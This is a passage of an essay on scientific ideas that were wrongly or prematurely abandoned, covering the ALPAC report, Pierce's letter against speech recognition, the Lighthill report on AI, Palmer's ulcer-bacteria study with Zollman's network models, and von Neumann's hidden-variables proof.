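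ALPAC therefore recommended supporting practical help for translators, including machine aids, and computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. In a German experiment, translators without a computer-made glossary of the technical terms in their text took 66 per cent longer on average than those with one. The committee wanted funders to judge computational linguistics on scientific merit. Some reviewers at the Academy feared that agencies would cut this work along with machine translation, so Pierce wrote an additional statement proposing $2.5 to $3 million a year for four or five research centres. By ALPAC's figures, the government had been spending an average of about $2 million a year on machine translation and related subjects.

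Readers mostly remembered the negative half of the ALPAC report. According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years, and interest in machine translation became almost shameful. But as with perceptrons, part of the decline came before the report. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and Georgetown had received no money after 1963. Others continued after the report, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. Hutchins also doubts the often repeated total of $20 million over ten years, which included military spending on computer equipment and $59,000 for ALPAC itself. He estimates that American translation research received perhaps $12 to $13 million.

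The technical judgement was correct for the methods of the time. Programs then relied on dictionaries and hand-written grammar rules, and *Translating and The Computer 36*, a conference volume, records that adding more linguistic modules to them did not make fully automatic translation much better. Around 1990, researchers at IBM made progress by estimating translation probabilities from Canadian parliamentary records in English and French. Neural networks trained on far larger collections of text later improved the results enough for everyday use.

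ALPAC's argument about need has held up less well. It considered only the American government's demand for English versions of Russian documents and, as Hutchins complains, overlooked international business. It also knew that requests for one free translation service were five times its capacity, but dismissed this on the grounds that people always want more of anything free. Demand proved enormous when web companies later offered free instant translation.

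### Pierce's letter against speech recognition research

In 1969 Pierce published a letter of his own, "Whither Speech Recognition?", in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He compared speech recognition's appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and wrote that many of the field's researchers behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers".

Pierce backed his insults with two arguments. The first was that people do not recognise speech sound by sound, but use their sense of what a conversation is about to guess what they have heard. He concluded that no machine could type whatever anyone said unless it had a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English. His second argument was that the work had been "an experience, not an experiment", because a typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed for obscure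 reasons, and nobody learned anything definite.

Bell Laboratories stopped its speech recognition research. Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, attributes the decision to the view in Pierce's letter, and says that work resumed several years later under Itakura, a visiting researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. By 1988 the laboratory had systems that recognised connected words from vocabularies of up to several hundred words, according to its summary, *Speech Recognition Research at AT&T Bell Laboratories* (1988).

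The effect elsewhere is less clear. Liberman (2010), in *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of the speech recognition pioneer, calls Pierce's letter even more devastating than the ALPAC report. He says that in the following decade most other American companies and universities worked on very limited problems or stayed out of the field. Yet the Pentagon's ARPA started a six-year speech understanding project in 1971, two years after the letter. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalls that ARPA funded work at Carnegie Mellon University and several other institutions. The agency declared the project a success but did not start another speech programme until 1986. The letter can't explain that gap by itself, since it had not prevented the earlier project.

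Jelinek led a group at IBM, which took up the subject in 1972 partly because the company feared that customers would run out of uses for faster computers. His group treated recognition as a problem of probability. Let A be the recorded sound and W a possible sequence of words. The program looks for

$$\hat W = \arg\max_W P(A\mid W)\,P(W),$$

the sequence for which the product of two probabilities is largest. P(A|W) is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound, and P(W) is the probability that anyone would say them at all. "Two ships" and "too ships" sound the same, so P(A|W) cannot separate them. P(W) can, because "two ships" is far more common.

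The group estimated P(W) by counting how often each word followed the two before it in IBM's internal correspondence. These counts alone would have given zero probability to any three-word sequence missing from that text, so the group combined them with the frequencies of word pairs and single words. The program could then use context to identify words, as Pierce had said people do, even though it didn't understand the conversation. By 1984 IBM's system could recognize speech from a 5,000-word vocabulary in nearly real time, although speakers had to pause between words and train it on their own voices.

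By 2010, according to Liberman, many small improvements had made speech recognition workable in many applications without a major breakthrough. Pierce may have been right that a perfect typewriter would need a native speaker's intelligence, but researchers could make a useful one without it, and without waiting for the science of language he wanted.

Pierce's complaint about method was sound, and it influenced how funding returned. When Charles Wayne started the 1986 programme at ARPA (by then called DARPA), he gave every group the same training and test data and scored their systems automatically. Researchers complained that it was like being back in kindergarten. The tests' main purpose at first was to convince sceptics that the programme would avoid the "glamour" and "deceit" Pierce had attacked, but they also showed gradual progress, which helped to justify further funding.

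### Lighthill's survey of AI

In the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more grant applications for AI, and researchers at Edinburgh wanted it to buy them an expensive American computer. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Lighthill for an independent view. Lighthill held the Lucasian chair of mathematics at Cambridge, was famous for his work on fluid flow and had directed the Royal Aircraft Establishment. He was an outsider to AI, and spent two months reading and talking to researchers before writing what he called a "highly personal view". Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, a study of Lighthill's papers and other archives, reports that he charged for thirty-nine full days at £12.60 a day.

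He finished the survey in July 1972. The council published it the next year with four replies, and the collection survives online as Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), in *Lighthill Report*. Lighthill divided the field into three categories:

- **A, advanced automation:** machines that replace people at particular tasks, such as reading print, translating or assembling products.
- **C, computer-based study of the central nervous system:** models that biologists and psychologists can compare with data about brains and behaviour.
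- **B, building robots, or the "bridge":** programs and devices that imitate human abilities without a practical use, supposedly to supply ideas to the other two. He included chess programs and programs that reason about toy blocks.

Lighthill thought that research on automation and on the brain had made respectable progress, though less than the researchers had hoped, and that the work meant to connect the two had failed. Without that connection, he saw no reason to treat AI as a single field. On machine translation, he relied on the ALPAC report, which he called a careful review.

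Lighthill praised more AI work than later accounts suggest. He admired DENDRAL, an American program that inferred the structure of molecules from measurements of their fragments, and credited its success to the detailed chemistry its designers had put into it. He described the programming languages that AI researchers had invented as invaluable. He spent several paragraphs on a recent MIT thesis by Terry Winograd about a program that conversed in English about a simulated table of blocks. He thought it brilliant but doubted that its methods would work for a wider range of subjects, since a large computer could only just manage a slow conversation about blocks.

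### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill gave one general reason for the disappointments, which he called the *combinatorial explosion*. Suppose a program searches for a sequence of moves that reaches a goal, with b choices at each step. There are then bᵈ sequences of d steps. With three choices and four steps, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 sequences, and a program can easily try them all. If the program knows about more objects and actions, and so has 30 choices at each step, there are 810,000 sequences of four steps and about 590 trillion of ten. A computer a thousand times as fast could search only about two steps further, because two more steps multiply the work by 900.

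This arithmetic is correct, but it applies only to programs that try every combination. AI researchers had known about the problem from the beginning and used *heuristics*, rules that direct a search towards promising moves or cut out useless ones. Chess programs used alpha-beta pruning. For example, a program might have to choose between moves A and B, with two possible replies to each. If the replies to A lead to positions worth 3 and 5 to the program, A is worth 3, because the opponent will choose the reply that is worse for the program. If the first reply to B leads to a position worth 2, B is worth at most 2, and the program can reject it without considering the other reply.

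Alpha-beta pruning always gives the same answer as a full search. With 30 choices at each of four steps, it can reduce the number of final positions examined from 810,000 to 1,799 if the program examines the best moves first. The number still grows exponentially with depth, but a program can search up to about twice as deep for the same amount of computation.

Lighthill knew about heuristics, but he objected that they contained human knowledge of one narrow subject, so the intelligence came from the programmer. He also doubted that they could control the combinatorial explosion in a program with broad knowledge. His argument was pessimistic, since the arithmetic doesn't rule out good general heuristics. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who mostly agreed with Lighthill, mentioned one general result in his reply. Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael had proved in 1968 that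 a program guided by estimates of the remaining distance will find the shortest route as long as those estimates are never too high. Needham doubted that there were many more such results to find.

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, called Lighthill's doubt about large programs "almost an act of faith". He accepted that nobody yet knew how to make a program develop its own heuristics for a new subject but saw no proof that it was impossible, which was a fair account of the evidence in 1972.

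### The replies and the televised debate

Most of the argument was about whether AI had a subject of its own. Sutherland proposed that B should stand for "basic" research into the mechanisms that make intelligent behaviour possible in machines or animals. He argued that this research had produced nearly all the field's new concepts and that without it the other two areas would run short of ideas and trained people. Donald Michie, who had founded Britain's oldest AI group at Edinburgh, compared robots to wind tunnels. Engineers build wind tunnels to test theories of aerodynamics, and aerodynamics, he wrote, connects aircraft design with the study of birds.

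John McCarthy of Stanford made the same objection in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (1974). Lighthill's categories had no place for what McCarthy considered AI's main scientific activity, the study of information and problem solving independently of both applications and brains. McCarthy argued that the methods a chess player needs depend more on chess than on whether the player has neurons or transistors. (The map of the field may have come from Michie himself. Agar found that Michie had drawn it for the same council in the 1960s as a dumbbell, with a question mark on the bar between computing and brain research.)

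Needham was not persuaded. He pointed out that several techniques Sutherland credited to AI were older, and called "artificial intelligence" a "rather pernicious label" for a mixture of activities too varied for a single policy. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who led a theoretical psychology unit at Edinburgh, also accepted most of Lighthill's criticism of AI as technology. But he thought AI's main scientific value lay in exact, testable models of human thought, and suggested the name "cognitive science" for the subjects AI would enrich. He thought Lighthill had paid too much attention to the brain's hardware and too little to its software.

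The defenders also criticised their own field. Sutherland judged much British work to be about seven years behind the leading American laboratories, though Michie disputed this. McCarthy criticised researchers who published that a computer had done something new without explaining how the program worked, much as Pierce had complained about speech research. He also wished that people who invented general schemes for intelligence would make more cautious predictions.

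Michie's most damaging criticism was of how Lighthill had gathered his evidence. Lighthill had listed about fifty people whose writings or comments had helped him, including McCarthy, Minsky and Nilsson, but according to Michie he had only read the work of those three and had not asked for their views. Michie also questioned why Lighthill had not asked to see the robot work when he visited Edinburgh. In June 1973 the BBC filmed Lighthill debating Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory at the Royal Institution in London.

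### How Lighthill's technical criticisms fared

Lighthill was right that the successful programs of his time depended on large amounts of hand-coded knowledge about narrow subjects. McCarthy answered that finding ways to represent such knowledge was itself a difficult research problem, which Lighthill had missed. Companies built many more programs on the DENDRAL pattern in the 1980s. Machine learning, in which programs extract what they need from large collections of examples, later reduced the need for hand-coding.

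Lighthill reported that the best chess programs played like good club players and lost easily to masters. McCarthy had bet £250 that a program would do much better by 1978, and he lost. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by searching very fast and evaluating positions with criteria that people had largely designed. This fits Lighthill's view that the computer contributed speed and humans contributed the intelligence. That view stopped being true of chess programs in general in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself, without copying human games.

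Lighthill wrote that machine recognition of handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", but it was one of the first of these obstacles to be overcome. By the 1990s banks were using neural networks trained with back-propagation to read handwritten cheques. He also considered the money spent on recognising ordinary speech "wholly wasted". That was a reasonable description of the results in 1972 but a poor prediction of the results over the next two decades.

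Lighthill's doubts about Winograd's program were also justified, because nobody managed to extend its hand-written methods from a table of blocks to open conversation. Large language models eventually achieved open conversation by learning from enormous amounts of text. Robots' hand-eye coordination improved more slowly, and much of that progress also came from training on data.

Lighthill reported a general view that it was unrealistic to expect highly general, self-organising systems with large stores of knowledge in the twentieth century. This forecast was correct, but it is the one in his report that people most easily overread. He explicitly declined to speculate about anything later, so the report does not support the claim that such systems would never exist.

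He also predicted that AI would split up over the next twenty-five years as each part joined the field that used it. Vision, speech and robotics research did develop into largely separate communities. But after about 2010, the same methods of training neural networks spread through all of them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had little to learn from one another.

### What the report caused, and the return of British funding

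According to the introduction to its online edition, the Lighthill report "provoked a massive loss of confidence in AI" among British academics and at the Science Research Council, which lasted almost a decade. The report did not propose any particular cut. Lighthill wrote that he was offering general considerations without costed recommendations, and he left decisions on projects to the council's committees. British AI was also already small. Michie estimated that the American effort was at least twenty times larger, and even Sutherland thought £1 million was too much to spend at once because there were too few good researchers.

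In 1972 the council's own long-range panel on computing had recommended special encouragement for machine intelligence, as Michie noted in his reply. Agar shows that the council gave Lighthill preliminary guidance, although his report appeared independent. Some of the council's doubts may therefore have come before the report, which makes it harder to treat the report as their original cause.

Agar traces Lighthill's hostility to the bridge category to his career-long belief that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. Lighthill told fellow applied mathematicians that a successful school needed some members in close contact with the places where people used its work. By that standard, automation could serve industry and brain modelling could serve neurobiology, but a search for general principles of intelligence served neither. His verdict on basic AI therefore depended heavily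 on his view of what science is for. Evidence about robots and chess programs could not settle whether that view was right, so McCarthy and Sutherland could accept most of his facts and still reject his verdict.

Conditions at Edinburgh mattered too. The sociologist James Fleck, whom Agar quotes, wrote that other departments were hostile to the AI groups there because the groups received so much publicity and did little teaching. In a 1982 letter, Lighthill claimed his report had helped Edinburgh by letting the university reorganise AI while Michie "moved to the sidelines". He was defending his own record, but the letter suggests that the report gave administrators an argument in a local dispute as well as a national one. On this evidence, the report probably deepened and prolonged the shortage of money for AI in Britain but was not its only cause.

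Funding returned on a large scale in the 1980s. In September 1982 the council, by then renamed the Science and Engineering Research Council, held a review meeting on "intelligent knowledge-based systems". The council accepted the meeting's findings, which became part of the Alvey programme, a national advanced computing effort prompted largely by Japan's plans for a new generation of computers. Needham, who had supported most of Lighthill's conclusions nine years earlier, joined the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer in recommending a "significant upgrading" of staff and facilities at Edinburgh. Nobody had yet found a general answer to the combinatorial explosion, but programs like DENDRAL, built on a great deal of knowledge about one subject, had become useful enough for governments and companies to want more of them.

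## The 1954 search for stomach bacteria and a model of early abandonment

A failed experiment, like an expert report, can turn researchers away from an idea. Philosophers of science often illustrate this with peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. The American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer looked for spiral bacteria in the stomachs of more than a thousand people and reported finding none in *Investigation of the Gastric Mucosa Spirochetes of the Human* (1954). For the next three decades, doctors treated ulcers mainly as a problem of stomach acid. Then two Australians, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, discovered that the main cause is a bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori*. They won a Nobel Prize for this in 2005.

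### Palmer's biopsies

Other researchers had seen such bacteria before Palmer. In 1938 J. L. Doenges reported finding them in 43 per cent of 242 stomachs, but he had examined the stomachs after death, when most of the tissue had decayed too far to show signs of disease. In 1940 A. Stone Freedberg and L. E. Barron found them in 13 of 35 patients who had had part of the stomach removed, but had no evidence that the bacteria caused illness.

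Palmer's sample was much larger and came from living people. He used a suction instrument to remove small pieces of the stomach lining, and examined 1,180 subjects, of whom a fifth were healthy and the rest had digestive complaints. (Marshall later gave the number of specimens as 1,140.) Palmer stained the tissue with haematoxylin and eosin, the usual dyes for showing cell structure, and saw nothing he could reasonably take for a spirochaete, a type of spiral bacterium. He thought the bacteria in earlier reports came from the mouth and multiplied only after death or close to ulcers.

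The stain was the main problem. In a pair of letters to *The Lancet*, *Unidentified curved bacilli on gastric epithelium in active chronic gastritis*, Warren and Marshall (1983) described bacteria that Warren had seen in 135 biopsies over three years. The bacteria were hard to see with haematoxylin and eosin, but a silver stain showed them well. Researchers already used silver stains routinely to find the spiral bacterium that causes syphilis, and Freedberg and Barron had stressed the importance of these stains in a paper that Palmer cited.

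Palmer may also have sampled the wrong part of the stomach. Warren saw the bacteria most consistently in the antrum, the lower end. Marshall and Warren (1984) write in *Unidentified curved bacilli in the stomach of patients with gastritis* that flexible fibre-optic instruments, introduced after Palmer's study, allowed doctors to take samples there. Marshall thought a false comparison with animals had also misled earlier researchers. The spiral bacteria in cats and monkeys live in the acid-producing upper part of the stomach and usually have more than two turns, while the human ones are shorter.

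Palmer's large sample made his result look stronger than it was. Suppose that a share p of people carry the bacteria and that the method detects them in a carrier with probability s. The chance of finding none in N people is then

$$(1-ps)^N.$$

Rollason, Stone and Rhodes (1984), in *Spiral organisms in endoscopic biopsies of the human stomach*, found spiral bacteria in 42 per cent of 310 biopsies in Birmingham. If that rate also held for Palmer's 1,180 subjects, nearly 500 of them were carriers. Even a method that detected only one carrier in a hundred would then have had less than a 1 per cent chance of missing them all. The sensitivity of Palmer's procedure, s, must therefore have been near zero, and a larger sample would not have helped. His data supported a conclusion only about what one stain shows in suction biopsies, and doctors who took them to mean that bacteria cannot live in the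 human stomach read too much into them.

Warren recalls in *Reminiscences on Helicobacter pylori* that when he first noticed the bacteria in 1979, it was a "known fact" that bacteria could not grow in the stomach. His colleagues challenged him to find more cases, and he soon saw the bacteria in about a third of biopsies. He and Marshall then studied 100 patients and found the bacteria in 58, including almost all those who had ulcers or active chronic gastritis, a lasting inflammation of the stomach lining. Their first attempts to grow the bacteria failed because the laboratory threw the cultures away after two days. The colonies need three or four days to appear, and nobody saw any until some plates stayed in the incubator over the Easter weekend of 1982.

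### How much Palmer's study mattered

Many histories treat Palmer's paper as the turning point. The historians Mark Kidd and Irvin Modlin credited it with "setting back gastric bacterial research by a further 30 years". Šešelja and Straßer, in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, reply that the study was not rigorous enough to deserve such influence, and that the bacterial explanation was still worth pursuing in the 1950s.

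In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) examined whether researchers were still pursuing the bacterial hypothesis in the years just before Palmer's 1954 paper. They searched the text of 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those just listed them among other factors. Words containing "acid" appeared in 145 of the papers.

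Their wider search of PubMed, a database of medical literature, also showed no drop after Palmer published. Ten of about 2,600 papers on peptic ulcers from 1943 to 1953 matched a search for bacteria, as did 13 of about 3,250 from 1954 to 1964, or about 0.4 per cent in each period. Most of the first ten were not about bacteria causing ulcers. The evidence covers only English-language papers in one database, and it starts too late to show when the decline began. Still, this research had almost disappeared from the journals before Palmer published, so it is hard to see how he could have ended it. Similarly, most of the American neural network groups had moved on before *Perceptrons* appeared.

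Radomski and colleagues describe several other reasons for the decline. Early supporters of the bacterial explanation had blamed the wrong organisms. In the 1910s Edward Rosenow argued that streptococci spread to the stomach from infected teeth and tonsils, and recommended surgery to remove the sources of infection. Other researchers could not reproduce his results, and it became clear that people could have such infections and stay healthy. During the Second World War, ulcers became so common among soldiers that many doctors blamed stress or an "ulcer type" of personality.

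Good evidence also supported the acid explanation. Lester Dragstedt showed that strong acid alone could produce ulcers, and in 1943 he introduced an operation that cut the nerve controlling acid secretion. The operation remained the most effective treatment until the late 1970s. According to the medical website Science-Based Medicine, neutralising or suppressing acid healed more than 90 per cent of ulcers, compared with about 30 per cent for a placebo. The ulcers tended to come back when treatment stopped, but a doctor who saw them heal had little reason to look for an infection.

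Palmer may have made the bacterial explanation harder to revive, because people who later found bacteria in the stomach had a published reason to dismiss them as contamination. In 1975, for instance, two British researchers saw bacteria in 80 per cent of patients with gastric ulcers but identified them as a common species that might have been a contaminant. Nobody has measured how often doctors had Palmer in mind when they dismissed such findings, partly because citation records from the period are sparse.

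### Zollman's model

The philosopher Kevin Zollman used a mathematical model in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) to study how a community can drop the better of two methods even though each member reasons sensibly. He took the model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, and in 2010 he applied an extended version to the ulcer case.

Each scientist chooses between an established method, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new one that may be better or worse. Scientists use the new method if they think it is probably better, and the old one otherwise. They then see their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, revise their beliefs by Bayes's rule, and choose again. Using the old method gives no information about the new one.

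Zollman's example has four medical researchers, A, B, C and D. To make his numbers concrete, suppose that the old treatment cures half of patients, and that the new one cures 60 per cent if it is better and 40 per cent if it is worse. C and D start out favouring the new treatment, so each tries it on one patient. The new treatment is better, but both patients fail to recover. A failure has probability 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so Bayes's rule multiplies the odds that it is better by 0.4/0.6, or 2/3, for each failure a researcher hears about. D, for example, starts with a belief of 0.66, or odds of 0.66/0.34 = 1.94. The two failures multiply these odds by 4/9, which reduces them to 0.86, or a belief of 0.463.

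| Researcher | Belief at the start that the new treatment is better | Belief if everyone hears of both failures | Belief if C and D do not hear of each other's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.299 | 0.299 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.316 | 0.410 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.463 | 0.564 |

If everyone hears of both failures, all four beliefs are below 0.5 and nobody uses the better treatment again, so no later evidence can correct the mistake. The chance of this happening in the first round is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent.

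In the last column, the four are in a ring, in the order A, C, B, D, and each hears only from the two neighbours. D then knows of one failure and carries on. If D's next three patients recover, B sees those results, reaches a belief of 0.59 and starts using the new treatment too. This depends on the order in the ring, because if C and D were neighbours, each would hear of the other's failure and both would give up.

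Abandoning a good method is therefore harder to correct than adopting a bad one. If the new treatment were worse, its users would keep seeing poor results and eventually stop. A group that wrongly drops a treatment no longer collects the results that could change its mind.

### Sparse and full communication

Zollman simulated groups of up to about ten scientists choosing between an old method and a new one that was always slightly better. He compared a *complete* network, in which everyone sees all the results, with a *cycle*, in which each scientist has two neighbours, and a *wheel*, which is a cycle with one member connected to everybody. He ran the simulation 10,000 times for each network. A run failed if everyone went back to the old method and succeeded if everyone became more than 99.99 per cent sure that the new one was better. The cycle succeeded most often and the complete network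 least often, but in successful runs the complete network was much the fastest and the cycle the slowest.

He then tried every possible network of up to six scientists, and the ones with fewer connections again tended to be more reliable. In four of the five most reliable six-person networks, removing any one connection would have split the group in two. After disappointing results with the new method, four times as many scientists switched methods in the complete network as in the most reliable one. The gain in reliability was modest, since every six-person network succeeded in 80 to 90 per cent of runs.

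In the 2010 version, scientists could hold a much wider range of beliefs about how well each method works. Groups again did better when their members disagreed for a while, which could happen if they shared fewer results or started with strong opinions. When Zollman combined the two conditions, many groups still had not agreed after 10,000 rounds. He concluded that a community needs *transient diversity*, in which members pursue different options long enough to test them but not forever.

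### Objections to the model

Zollman believed that sparse networks were more reliable whatever the gap between the two methods. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested this by repeating his simulations with other settings. He had given the old method a success rate of 0.5 and the new one 0.501. With ten scientists each running 1,000 trials a round, the cycle's advantage fell below 2 percentage points when the new method's rate was 0.51, and disappeared at 0.525 and above.

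A small gap between the two possibilities makes misleading rounds common. With Zollman's settings, a scientist has to tell a method that should succeed 501 times in 1,000 from one that should succeed 499 times, but chance alone typically moves the count by about 16. At 0.525, the expected counts are 525 and 475, so a single round usually separates them.

Larger groups also lost most of the benefit. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better method in 99.12 per cent of runs and the cycle in all of them, but the cycle took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the complete network. The cycle's advantage grew when there were fewer trials per round. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that limiting communication helps only when a few researchers with little data are comparing methods that are almost equally good. They never saw the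 complete network succeed more often than the cycle in this model, so the cycle may have a tiny advantage even where they could not detect one.

They point out that it would be odd to share less data when data are scarce, and they suggest other ways to avoid giving up too soon. Scientists could be more stubborn, sometimes try the method they think is worse, or require more data before rejecting anything. These measures keep both methods in use while everyone still sees all the results. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, scientists who often experimented with the apparently worse method did better in a complete network than in a cycle.

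Zollman's point about transient diversity still holds in all the models that Rosenstock and colleagues discuss. But Wu and O'Connor (2022) warn in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that whatever keeps a community diverse can also do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works.

The ulcer case fits the model less well than Zollman supposed. In the model, results mislead only by chance, so enough data will correct them. Palmer's error was systematic, and another thousand biopsies with the same stain would probably have misled him again. Šešelja and Straßer think the problem was too little information flow rather than too much. Freedberg and Barron's advice about silver stains was already in print, and more attention to it might have exposed the weakness of Palmer's method. Radomski and colleagues add that a widely read mistake also has more potential critics. They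 doubt that historians will easily find another case in which misleading results spread through a whole field and made it drop the better theory.

Abandonment also sustained itself in the ulcer case, but not in the way the model describes. Researchers kept reporting stomach bacteria but did not treat the findings as evidence about ulcers. Marshall noted in 1983 that pathologists did not routinely silver-stain stomach biopsies, so they overlooked the bacteria even after better instruments had given them plenty of tissue. If a few laboratories had routinely silver-stained some of their biopsies, they could have found the bacteria much earlier, whatever they believed about the cause of ulcers.

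## Von Neumann's 1932 proof against hidden variables

Palmer's experiment misled doctors because his stain could not show the bacteria he was looking for. A mathematical proof can mislead even if every step is valid, when it depends on an assumption that few readers examine. The standard example in physics is a theorem about quantum mechanics that John von Neumann published in a 1932 book. Many physicists took it to mean that quantum randomness cannot come from unseen properties of particles. In 1952 David Bohm published a working theory in which it does. John Bell then worked out why the proof had not excluded Bohm's theory, which led him to a much stronger theorem.

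### The question

A tossed coin seems random only because nobody knows the force, direction and air resistance well enough to predict the result. Quantum mechanics predicts only probabilities for most measurements, and particles prepared in the same way can give different results. *Hidden variables* are hypothetical properties, missing from quantum mechanics, that would fix each result in advance.

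The simplest case is the spin of a particle such as a silver atom. A physicist sends the atom through a magnet, which deflects it one way or the other. The result is +1 or −1 in suitable units, whichever way the magnet points. A magnet has only one orientation at a time, so nobody can measure the spin along two directions, x and y, at the same time.

### The proof and its decisive assumption

Von Neumann considered large collections of similar systems, or *ensembles*, and the average result Exp(R) of measuring a quantity R in each. If hidden variables existed, an ensemble would consist of smaller groups in which every quantity always had the same value. Such groups are *dispersion-free*, and in them the average is simply that value. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, list the four assumptions from which von Neumann argued that no such groups exist:

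1. Every quantity has an average in every ensemble, and the average is not negative if the quantity cannot be.
2. Averages add, so Exp(R + S) = Exp(R) + Exp(S), even if nobody can measure R and S together.
3. Each quantity corresponds to one operator (in simple cases a square table of numbers), and a function of the quantity corresponds to the same function of the operator.
4. The operator for a sum of quantities is the sum of their operators.

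From these he derived that the averages in any ensemble have the form

$$\mathrm{Exp}(R) = \mathrm{Tr}(UR),$$

where U is an operator that describes the ensemble and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of the table. No U describes a dispersion-free group. For each direction in the abstract space on which the operators act, there is a quantity whose only possible results are 0 and 1. In a dispersion-free group its average must also be 0 or 1. But the formula makes this average change smoothly as the direction turns, so it cannot jump from 0 to 1 and must be the same for all directions. That is impossible, because the averages for a full set of perpendicular directions add up to 1.

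Spin shows how much the proof depends on the second assumption. The operator for "spin along x plus spin along y" equals √2 times the operator for spin along the direction halfway between them. A physicist can therefore measure the sum by pointing the magnet in that direction and multiplying the result by √2, which gives +√2 or −√2. If a particle had definite values for x and y, each would be +1 or −1, and their sum would be −2, 0 or 2. None of these equals +√2 or −√2, so no assignment of definite values can satisfy the assumption.

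The averages do add up. If the spin along x is always +1 for some group of particles, quantum mechanics predicts an average of 0 along y, and a result of +1 along the halfway direction about 85.4 per cent of the time. The average of the sum is √2 × (0.854 − 0.146), or 1, which equals the sum of the averages, 1 + 0. This rule always holds for averages in quantum mechanics, but von Neumann also applied it to dispersion-free groups, where an average is a single particle's value.

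### Hermann's objection

Grete Hermann, a German mathematician and philosopher, identified this problem in a 1935 essay. She wrote that the proof "stands or falls" with the rule that averages add. Quantum mechanics justifies that rule for an ensemble whose members share a quantum state. But if some undiscovered feature divided the ensemble into smaller groups, the rule might not hold within each group. Assuming that it does means assuming that no such feature affects the results, which is what von Neumann had set out to prove.

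Hermann sent an earlier version of her critique to several leading physicists in 1933. Letters discussed by Dieks (2018) in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* show that Niels Bohr, Werner Heisenberg and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker read it and discussed a joint reply, although Mermin (1993) writes in *Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell* that physicists seem to have ignored her entirely. Weizsäcker conceded at once that the mathematics alone could not exclude a deterministic extension of quantum mechanics, but he thought there were strong physical reasons not to expect one. Hermann noted his concession with surprise.

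Grete Hermann's published essay had little effect. It appeared in a philosophical series that few physicists read, and her four-page summary in a major science journal did not mention von Neumann. Del Santo (2026), in *Schrödinger's unpublished hidden-variable model in the 1944–45 debate*, repeats another possible explanation, that she was young, a woman and an outsider. Her conclusion was also unlikely to prompt a search for hidden variables. After long discussions with Heisenberg, she had decided they were unnecessary because physicists could identify the causes of a quantum result after the event.

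### Models from the 1940s and Bohm's theory

In a 1943 lecture the mathematician Edmund Whittaker cited von Neumann and declared hidden determinism "definitely disproved" for certain phenomena. He added a simpler argument of his own about polarised light. A photon passes through a polarising filter with probability cos²φ, where φ is the angle between the filter and the photon's polarisation. Turning the filter while the photons are in flight therefore changes the share that pass, which Whittaker argued could not happen if each photon carried a label that meant "pass" or "reflect".

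Erwin Schrödinger, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, drafted a reply that he never published. He replaced the two labels with a number λ, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the photon pass if λ is at least sin²φ. The share that passes is then 1 − sin²φ, which is cos²φ. At 30° the threshold is 0.25, so a photon with λ = 0.4 passes, but at 60° the threshold is 0.75 and the same photon does not. A photon that passes gets the new number

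$$\lambda' = \frac{\lambda - \sin^2\varphi}{\cos^2\varphi}.$$

The new numbers are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the model also works for a second filter. Schrödinger wanted to show that nobody had ruled out determinism, though he did not believe in it himself.

The physicist Heinrich Pelzer had published a similar model in 1944. He credited von Neumann with pointing out that the model had to handle several filters in a row, so von Neumann evidently knew of at least one attempt to build the kind of model he had supposedly proved impossible. The mathematician Henry Piaggio wrote in *Nature* the same year that such proofs show at best that "the impossibility holds for the problem as formulated".

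Bohm's 1952 theory developed an idea from the 1920s by the French physicist Louis de Broglie, in which a wave guides each particle. The particles always have exact positions, which are the hidden variables, and the wave determines their velocities. If their starting positions follow the probabilities that quantum mechanics assigns, their later positions do too, and the theory makes the same predictions as quantum mechanics.

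Bohm avoided von Neumann's conclusion because, in his theory, most measurements do not reveal a value that the particle already had. For example, a particle in a box with perfectly reflecting walls can be at rest. Measuring its momentum changes the wave, which sets the particle moving, and the experimenter finds it travelling left or right with equal probability. The measured momentum depends on both the particle and the apparatus, so such results need not obey the addition rule in each individual case.

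According to Bohm, von Neumann considered Bohm's theory correct and "even elegant", but expected difficulties extending it to spin. Others still treated the theorem as decisive. Eleven years after Bohm's papers, Jauch and Piron (1963) offered a strengthened version in *Can Hidden Variables be Excluded in Quantum Mechanics?*. *Alain Aspect's experiments on Bell's theorem* (2022), a history of the later laboratory tests, reports that nobody could explain how the proof and its counterexample could both be valid. Bohm had offered an explanation, but Bell found it unclear. It seemed to imply that a theory could be exempt from the theorem only if some of its hidden variables belonged to the measuring apparatus.

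### From Bell's diagnosis to a testable theorem

Bell (1966), in *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics*, independently raised Hermann's objection that only averages over hidden states need to obey the addition rule. He proved this with a model of a single spin in which the hidden variable belongs to the particle alone.

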